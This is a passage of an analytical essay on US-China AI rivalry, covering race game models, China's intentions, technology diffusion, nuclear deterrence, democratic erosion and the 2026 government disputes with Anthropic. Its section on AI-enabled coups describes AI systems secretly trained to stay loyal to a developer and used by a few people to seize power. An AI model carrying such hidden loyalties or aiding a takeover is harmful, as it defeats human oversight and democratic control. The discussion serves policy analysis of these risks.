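In this model, the full risk arises as soon as one state accelerates, so a second racer adds no danger. In the example above, however, the second racer raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.3. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that including this kind of added risk would change the game. They also study a version in which states choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In that version, caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. If that is right, agreement will become harder as AGI gets closer.

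*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which a catastrophe harms every state equally. The harm therefore cancels out when a state compares moving first with letting its rival do so. As a result, a greater risk doesn't deter anyone, and states may deploy AI even when they expect deployment to leave them worse off. This is plausible if somebody is going to build the system anyway and the danger is the same whoever does it. If a state can make a catastrophe less likely by holding back, as in the worked example, the harm doesn't cancel out.

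Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach an assurance game less formally. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a rival that races 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because victory may not bring dominance. A state still has no reason to hold back, because it does equally well either way against a restrained rival and better by racing against one that races. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but this last change produces the result, so their case depends heavily on whether cooperation can work.

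### Whether China is racing, and who says that it is

If China is already racing as hard as it can, American restraint would do little to prevent a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that it is. In his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he says that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is about superintelligence, and China does compete in AI more broadly, as its 2017 plan made clear.

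Transformer's history of the idea, written by someone who worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the underlying research, gives examples of American companies using it. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun a huge state project to build AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a website aimed at Californians and funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried the claim that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

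Some of those who spread the idea of a race had no commercial interest in it. Transformer also credits research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that is now called Coefficient Giving and is Transformer's own main funder. Nvidia's commercial interest led it to oppose the export controls that others justified by the race. Whether the idea is correct depends on the evidence about China, not on the motives of those who spread it.

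Most of the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government is not racing to superintelligence. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on applying AI across the economy, according to Transformer. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build superintelligence would require. Spending is also far lower than in the United States. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

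Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. The Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 says the country will explore ways to develop "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", which sounds less momentous. China's low spending may reflect a shortage of chips and capital more than a lack of ambition. Public documents also can't rule out a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues describe only how China talks and behaves in public.

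Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right about China's declared policy, but less clearly right about its companies, and it is uncertain how long the policy will last. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American AI Action Plan, with its talk of global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but if such talk weakens those people, a false story about a race could become true.

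The same evidence weakens the argument about war. A government that doesn't believe superintelligence will give one country a decisive advantage has little reason to attack another country to keep it from building one. If American officials persuade Beijing that the winner will dominate the world, they will give it a reason to race and to consider an attack.

### If only one side holds back

The obvious objection is that a state that holds back gives its rival the lead. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes this reasoning, summarizes it as the belief that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. The worked example partly supports the objection, because a state whose rival is certain to race gets −5 from restraint and 5 from racing.

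Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. This is a fair criticism of people who treat China's choice as fixed. It is less useful to a government that thinks China will probably race. The example requires 75 percent confidence that China will show restraint, and believing that China is probably not certain to race falls well short of that.

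A large enough danger would justify a state holding back even if its rival races. If the risk is 0.05 with only one state racing, a state whose rival is racing does better to hold back once the risk with both racing exceeds about 0.37. But few governments are likely to act on a risk estimate that high without much better evidence than they have now.

But restraint can be partial. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state can work on AI safety by itself and share the results, since no country gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This made both countries safer, and neither had to give up any weapons. Unlike these devices, some methods for controlling AI also make it more useful, so sharing them would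 help a rival catch up.

A state that is ahead can also use part of its lead to slow down. To slow down for longer than its lead allows, it would need good evidence that its rival was slowing down too.

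## The case that an AI lead does not decide national power

A state with the best AI model still needs companies, officials and soldiers who use it well. It also needs factories and power stations to build what the model designs, and allies who will fight alongside it. Some scholars expect these things, much more than a lead in frontier models, to decide which states become powerful. Their view does not depend on whether the United States and China are racing, because it concerns what the winner would gain.

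### Why diffusion may matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who criticised Anthropic's *2028*, gives the historical argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The usual account is that one great power overtakes another by dominating a new industry, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and earning exceptional profits before others catch up. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies work differently. These are inventions like electricity, with so many uses that they eventually change most of the economy. Firms have to redesign factories and retrain workers before they gain much, so the benefits take decades and come from many industries at once. The country that spreads the technology through its economy fastest pulls ahead, even if the technology was invented elsewhere. Ding thinks this depends more on having many competent engineers than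 a few brilliant scientists.

One of his cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output per person was about three-quarters of Britain's in 1870 and 8 percent above it in 1913. Germany led the most scientific of the new industries and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, yet its output per person in 1913 was still well below Britain's.

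Ding's explanation is machine tools, the powered lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to an exact size. British engineers had invented many of them, but American manufacturers went further in using them to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Workers could then assemble a product without filing each piece to fit. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineers agreed on standard screw sizes. Both helped methods that worked in one industry spread to the next.

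The case fits the theory but can't prove it, because the United States also had cheap land, plentiful raw materials and a fast-growing population. The theory also doesn't automatically favour China, since Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them.

Wider use of AI can outweigh a better model. Suppose an American model raises the output of each firm that uses it by 10 percent, and an older Chinese model does so by 8 percent. If the firms using AI account for 30 percent of the American economy and 60 percent of the Chinese one, American output rises by 3 percent and Chinese output by 4.8 percent. To match the Chinese gain without more users, the American model would have to raise its users' output by 16 percent.

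### Turning a capability into power

Jacob Stokes applies similar reasoning to AGI in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, published in August. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. It could then change the balance between the United States and China through five mechanisms:

- **Economic growth and productive capacity.**
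- **The global information environment:** one state could consolidate its influence over what people around the world read and believe.
- **New military capabilities.**
- **Large-scale misalignment or loss of control:** misaligned AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend.
- **Downstream political effects:** AGI changes societies and governments, for instance by weakening social cohesion.

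Building AGI first could weaken a country as well as strengthen it. The country could lose control of the AGI, or mass unemployment could set its citizens against one another.

Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to convert it into wealth, power and influence. The system would need to do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. He expects that this conversion will sometimes be unworkable. For example, a model that designs a better warship adds little to a navy whose shipyards are already full.

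James Fearon describes the same obstacle in his essay for Kreps and colleagues. If AGI found a brilliant way to make swarms of drones work together, people would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The people involved want different things and keep information to themselves, and Fearon doubts that intelligence alone can overcome this. He suggests that the most important military effects of AGI may go to the country that best uses it to improve its arms industry, which depends mostly on government and organisation.

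But Stokes also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and to rehearse when it might intervene to stop China from building it. This advice makes sense only if coming second could be very dangerous, so his argument is better read as a warning that a lead is not enough than as a claim that it doesn't matter.

### More than one race

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, objects to treating AI competition as a single race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he writes that the United States and China are not converging on the same path to AI leadership. In an earlier paper, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre of RAND divided the contest into at least five races. These include races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy while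 managing the disruption, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. A country could win the race to innovate and still lose the other three.

Chinese developers compete in other ways because of both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Compute is the obvious constraint. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told The Wire China (2026) that Chinese developers were keeping pace by getting more out of much less compute. On policy, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) connects China's term "general AI" with manufacturing productivity and models tailored to particular industries.

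A RAND comparison of 1,181 Chinese and American AI developers found a similar division, according to *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Only about a fifth of the developers in each country build general-purpose models. American developers concentrate more on software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, while Chinese developers concentrate more on robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy.

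Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, points out that Chinese leaders might even be content for Americans to reach AGI first, because they could copy it and expect to put it to better use. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, wants the United States to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI. Otherwise, he thinks, China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

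### Which country uses more AI

If diffusion decides power, the figures to watch are those for use, and they contradict one another.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using generative AI | 31.3% (early 2026) | 16.3% (2025) | Microsoft |
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS and Coleman Parkes, 2024) | 65% | 83% | CSIS |
| Organisations using AI (McKinsey, 2025) | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | CSIS |
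| Factory robots in operation (2024) | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | CSIS |

The American figure in the first row comes from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and The Wire China reports Microsoft's figure for China. The other rows come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, which concludes that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion.

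Other estimates of Chinese use are far higher than Microsoft's. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 million people in China were using generative AI. Microsoft's rate implies about 160 million, based on CSIS's figure for the working-age population. In a 2026 survey, 89 percent of Chinese adults who were online said they had used AI tools in the past year (S&P Global, 2026).

The gap is partly due to definitions, since a survey that counts anyone who used AI once in a year will find more users than one that counts only regular users. Microsoft also estimates use from activity on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage of parts of China is limited. The Wire China adds that people who run adapted copies of open-weight models are hard to count. The 16.3 percent figure is therefore probably too low,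 though it's hard to tell by how much.

The figures for industry are also hard to compare. From December 2025 to May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used AI, as did about 37 percent of those with at least 250 employees, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026). Between 20 and 23 percent of businesses expected to use it within six months. In China, AI had reached more than 34 percent of "key scenarios" in manufacturing by the first half of 2026, according to a report on a Chinese state news site (刘, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, 2026). The American survey covers businesses across the economy, while the Chinese figure covers selected uses in factories, so the higher Chinese figure doesn't show that Chinese industry is ahead.

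Government use of AI is the least clear, because these surveys cover people and companies but not ministries or armies. The Wire China reports that the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called in October 2025 for more AI in public health and social governance. American forces have used a frontier model in war. Neither fact shows which government uses AI more or uses it better.

China has a clearer advantage in the robots and electricity that factories and data centres need. It has five times as many factory robots as the United States, and CSIS reports that it generates more than twice as much electricity. The United States is stronger in cloud computing, which makes it easier for a company to start using AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world cloud market.

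These figures show that leading in models doesn't guarantee wide use. The United States ranked only 21st on Microsoft's measure in early 2026, and Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* draws the same conclusion from the American case. But wide use doesn't make a country powerful either, since the United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70.1 percent, and remains a small state. The effect on relative power depends on how much a country's use of AI adds to its economic output and military strength, which the surveys don't measure.

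### If AI automates research

Unlike lathes and electric motors, AI might be able to design its own successors. The leading country's models could then improve so quickly that it gained more from using them narrowly than a rival gained from using its own models widely. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that automated research lets the American model raise its users' output by 50 percent while the Chinese model's gain stays at 8 percent. American output would then rise by 15 percent and Chinese output by 4.8 percent, even though twice as large a share of the Chinese economy uses AI.

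AI could also shorten diffusion from the decades Ding describes to a few years. Factories had to change their layout to get the most from electric motors, but an AI system that could learn a job as a new employee does might require much less reorganisation.

This is a serious reply, because Ding's evidence comes from technologies that people had to improve and install without the technology's help. But it holds only if the follower is slow to copy the leader's models. Where the gains depend on physical work, it also requires robots or very rapid construction, because faster research alone would not speed up that work. The reply is therefore most convincing for software and cyber operations, and less convincing for shipbuilding.

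### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Even an enormous economic lead might not let one nuclear power dictate to another. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its superiority, hasn't persuaded it to give them up. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a conflict between great powers resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

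Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. In an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani for 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez describes three ways some theorists think AI could remove this capability. AI might disable the networks that command a rival's weapons, greatly improve missile defence, or find all of the weapons so that an attacker could destroy them at once. The first country to do this could coerce its rivals as no state has before. An article in Lawfare therefore treats nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI, as the most important element of the race.

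Fearon doubts that AI could enable an attacker to find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time, and could not rehearse the attack under real conditions. If it had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, it would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 percent per target, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one survived. The defender can also add decoys, or move missile submarines into lakes such as Superior and Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters can't reach them.

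A cyberattack on command networks is more worrying because one flaw could disable many weapons at once, so their failures would no longer be independent. Fearon proposes isolating those networks rigorously from outside ones and protecting essential radio messages with strong encryption and printed code tables. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks recovered.

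Missile defence must cope with weapons that change course unpredictably and with large numbers of decoys. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Fearon notes that smugglers get large quantities of drugs past governments determined to stop them, and that a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defence.

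Those who fear a breakthrough, such as Aschenbrenner, who describes tiny drones and vast numbers of interceptors, reply that superintelligence could solve problems that look impossible to humans. Fearon admits he has no answer to some imaginable powers, such as control over the minds of a country's leaders. But no policy can protect against an AI that is assumed to have any power physics permits, and he thinks people couldn't trust even their own government with such powers.

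Fearon seems to have the stronger argument where a state has a large, varied arsenal and time to adapt. His case is weaker for a state with few weapons, or if the leader gains its advantage before its rivals have moved their submarines and rebuilt their networks. He concedes that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed in the short run, and that restoring deterrence could be costly and dangerous. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, nuclear states that trust their second-strike forces appear less likely to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

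Most democracies have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's argument applies to them only as far as a nuclear ally will take risks to defend them. He concedes that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will usually favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground. An AI lead could therefore decide the fate of a smaller democracy even if the United States and China remain unable to conquer each other.

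### Observations that would separate the two views

The most useful evidence would come after AI takes over most of the research at a leading laboratory. If competitors with steady access to chips still match each new model within a few months, leading does not give a lasting advantage. If they take longer to catch up with each generation, Ding's historical cases become a poor guide to AI competition.

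Testing Ding's theory with economic data would take several years. The theory implies that a country that uses older AI models widely should see faster productivity growth than one that uses better models less widely, other things being equal. If productivity grew faster in the country with better models over that period, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

The clearest sign that AI had undermined nuclear deterrence would be that a navy could reliably track its rival's missile submarines, and that the rival couldn't hide them again by moving them or adding decoys. Governments would try to keep this secret. Outsiders might notice only that a nuclear state had begun to build new kinds of weapon, but a state may do that while its existing deterrent still works, as Russia's torpedo shows.

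## The case that rivalry weakens democracy at home

Even if an AI lead matters less than its advocates expect, governments that believe in its importance may rule differently at home. Critics of the race fear several changes that could happen in a country that still holds elections. They fear that politicians will drop rules for AI companies to avoid falling behind a rival, and that presidents and companies will make decisions in secret that legislatures used to debate. They also fear that once machines do much of the fighting and working, a government will have less reason to care what its citizens want.

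### Rivalry as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, and its supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, and asks whether deregulation would make them safer.

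"Mutually Assured Deregulation," by Gilad Abiri, argues that a country would not make itself safer by giving up AI oversight to move faster. Abiri thinks any lead would be brief because other countries catch up quickly. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also thinks that rules don't slow companies down much, since clear rules reduce uncertainty about who is liable for what. In his view, a country without oversight is more exposed to hacking and disinformation now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control. If every country gives up oversight to gain speed, they all end up less safe, which explains the paper's title.

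The point about a lasting lead can also support the opposite conclusion, since a narrow lead is easier to lose through delay. Abiri replies that it makes no sense to trade permanent safety for temporary speed, but that depends on how much a country can do with the lead while it lasts. Much of the research he cites on the cost of rules concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. That research, like the low estimates of what safety laws would add to training costs, provides little evidence about the effects of a deliberate slowdown.

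Abiri's argument is also about security, so it needs another step to show harm to democracy. An elected legislature that chooses light rules is still governing. Fear of a rival harms democracy when it cuts off debate or takes the decision away from legislators who want to act. The House's ban would have taken the decision away by stopping fifty state legislatures from regulating AI while Congress had passed no general law of its own. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the argument about China doesn't always succeed.

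Federal officials have kept trying to block state AI laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a bipartisan draft bill released in June 2026 would temporarily override some of these laws, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Meanwhile, New York and California have passed laws on frontier models. Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* argues that the largest AI companies profit from the race whoever wins, and that their lobbying increasingly directs American government power. The essay also says that governments can resist with antitrust law, human rights protections and public alternatives to corporate AI.

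### The garrison state and the Cold War

In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell published "The Garrison State", an essay about where a constant danger of war might lead. He described a world in which "specialists on violence", meaning soldiers and police, have replaced businessmen as the most powerful group. Bombers have made civilians as vulnerable as troops, which gives rulers a reason to organise the whole population for war. Everyone has to work, and propaganda keeps up morale. The rulers still talk about democracy, but they hold plebiscites instead of contested elections and let the legislature fall out of use. Lasswell offered this as a possibility for scholars to test, and he hoped democracies would avoid it.

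The Cold War was a fairly good test of the prediction that rivalry would produce a garrison state, since Americans lived under the threat of nuclear attack for about forty years. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), Aaron Friedberg, another political scientist, explained why the United States did not become one. He traced American policy on taxes, conscription, industrial planning, arms production and research from the 1940s onward. In each area, some officials wanted the state to take more power, and Congress, business or taxpayers resisted. Congress refused to require military training for all young men. The government bought most weapons from private companies instead of making them in its own arsenals, and in 1973 it stopped drafting soldiers. Defence spending fell from about 14 percent of national output in 1953 to about 5 percent in the late 1970s.

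Friedberg credits the separation of powers and Americans' widespread suspicion of the state with restraining the government. He also thinks this restraint helped the United States win the Cold War, because its economy stayed healthy while the Soviet Union exhausted its own. If he is right, a democracy can keep its checks on government power and still beat its rival.

But he studied one rich country with an ocean on either side, so it's hard to know how much credit its institutions deserve. His evidence also mostly covers how much the state took and directed, not what it hid. During the same decades, the FBI spied on civil rights leaders, and presidents ordered covert operations that most of Congress didn't know about until a Senate committee investigated in 1975.

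Comparisons between countries are less reassuring. In a 2010 article, "Outside-In", the political scientist Douglas Gibler found that states facing threats to their territory tended to have fewer institutions that could block the executive than other states did. He argues that opposition parties rally to the leader when the homeland is in danger, and the leader uses their support to weaken those institutions. This may describe Taiwan or Poland better than the United States, since China doesn't threaten to take American land.

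American courts have a mixed record in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills before a strike could stop arms production. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize the mills, and he returned them. Eight years earlier, the same court had upheld the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

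### Whether states will still need their citizens

Lasswell's rulers at least needed people to work and fight. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviews research on why elites shared power and finds that they often did so because they needed something from the public. Rulers could raise large armies more easily if they extended political rights, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Citizens also asked for the vote in return for the higher taxes that paid for wars. Industrial employers came to depend on educated workers, which gave those workers bargaining power. If AI can replace soldiers and workers, governments will have less need to make such bargains. Von Knebel thinks the greatest threats to democracy are the automation of labour and the inequality it may bring, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger.

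John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth make the argument about war at length in *Forged Through Fire* (2017), which compares states from ancient Athens to the twentieth century. Poor Athenians rowed the city's warships and gained a share in governing it. Medieval kings relied on small numbers of armoured horsemen and conceded little to peasants. When governments began to need mass armies again, ordinary men had something to bargain with. Because the two scholars chose which cases to compare, the book can't show how often war had this effect.

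Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage have more systematic evidence, though it concerns taxes rather than votes. For *Taxing the Rich* (2016), they collected top income and inheritance tax rates in twenty countries over two centuries and compared countries that had mobilised large armies for war with those that had not. The countries that mobilised raised taxes on the rich much more, while extending the vote made little difference by itself. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage attribute such increases to a demand for fairness: if the state conscripts poor men to fight, it should take more from rich men who stay at home. Their findings support the idea that people win concessions, though not necessarily the vote, when the state needs them.

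The link between mass armies and voting rights has plenty of exceptions. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without allowing free elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without the pressure of a mass war. Swiss men served in a citizen army for generations, but Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Mass armies seem to help people who can already organise and make demands.

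Gibler's result and the research on mass armies can both be right, because a war can weaken the checks on a government and also widen the vote. During the First World War, Britain's Parliament let ministers rule much of national life by regulation from 1914, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. A rivalry over AI could weaken the checks without widening the vote, since a state competing in AI needs chips and power stations more than recruits.

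The end of the American draft in 1973 is a partial test of this fear. About one American in twelve served in the military in 1945, compared with roughly one in 260 on active duty today, but nobody lost the vote when the draft ended. So rights can outlast the need that helped produce them. But the government still needed Americans to work and pay taxes, and advanced AI might reduce that need too.

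States funded by oil are the closest examples of governments that don't depend on their people's work. Von Knebel notes that the Gulf states have stayed authoritarian despite their wealth. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that income that doesn't depend on citizens is most dangerous where democratic institutions are weak when it arrives.

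### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Citizens could also lose their leverage suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the Forethought institute point out that anyone who wants to overthrow a democracy needs help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. AI that can do their jobs would let a few people act without them.

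Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI lets 20 people do the same work, the chance rises to 82 percent. Real conspirators influence one another, so these figures only illustrate why the number of people involved matters.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. A developer could secretly train its systems to keep serving its own leaders even after the army adopts them. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

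Competition with another state could increase all of these risks. An army rushing to keep up may deploy autonomous weapons before anyone has inspected them properly, and secrecy limits who can check AI systems for secret loyalties. A single national project would give a few people control of the best models, a danger Katzke and Futerman saw in an American project. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the best systems for more than one institution. An army could adopt the first two without losing much strength. Wider access is harder because it also gives foreign spies more people to target.

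Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the argument assumes AI reliable enough to replace most of the people a coup now needs. But the precautions would have to be in place before such AI exists, because whoever controls it could then block them.

### The executive order and the withdrawal of two models

In the early summer of 2026, the argument against regulation and the government's emergency powers both affected American policy within a few weeks. President Trump had planned to sign an order on the cyber risks of frontier models on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The concern was that the order could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*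 (2026).

Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it told officials to create classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. A clause rules out using it to create mandatory licences. Fear of losing the race evidently helped to weaken the order, but the order still increased oversight. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

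Ten days later, in a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department required one company, Anthropic, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from everyone.

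The department had most likely used a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The law lets officials tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for something that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. They did not publish the letter or their reasons. Anthropic said the concern was a reported way around the models' safeguards, which it considered minor and common to other companies' models. Officials feared more generally that military intelligence in China or Russia would misuse the models, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

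By 27 June the department had let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter). Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on standards and future releases, though the letter gave no details. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

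For nearly three weeks in 2026, nobody could use two of the world's most capable models without permission from an official acting under a secret letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026). This is the clearest evidence from 2026 that security powers can move decisions away from the legislature.

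On the other hand, Anthropic was free to announce what had happened, and the controls did not last. Congress also noticed quickly. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter dated 18 June that questioned this new use of the export law.

In this episode, an administration that had just rejected mandatory licences imposed one when it became worried. Just Security points out that without broader safety rules, the department may be able to act only through one-off private orders. Blocking legislation in the name of the race can therefore give companies more to fear from the executive and leave the public knowing less about what the executive is doing.

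### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, over how the armed forces could use Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account. In July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

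That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law.

On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

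Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two procurement laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Judges refuse to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims |
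| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Judges uphold the exclusion by 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department's whole justification was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not do this, because it has no access to its models once the department has deployed them. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

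Lin did not believe the government's stated fear. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat. The day after the formal designation, the under secretary who had written the memorandum emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had not first given it a fair chance to respond. But she left the department free to choose another supplier and rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

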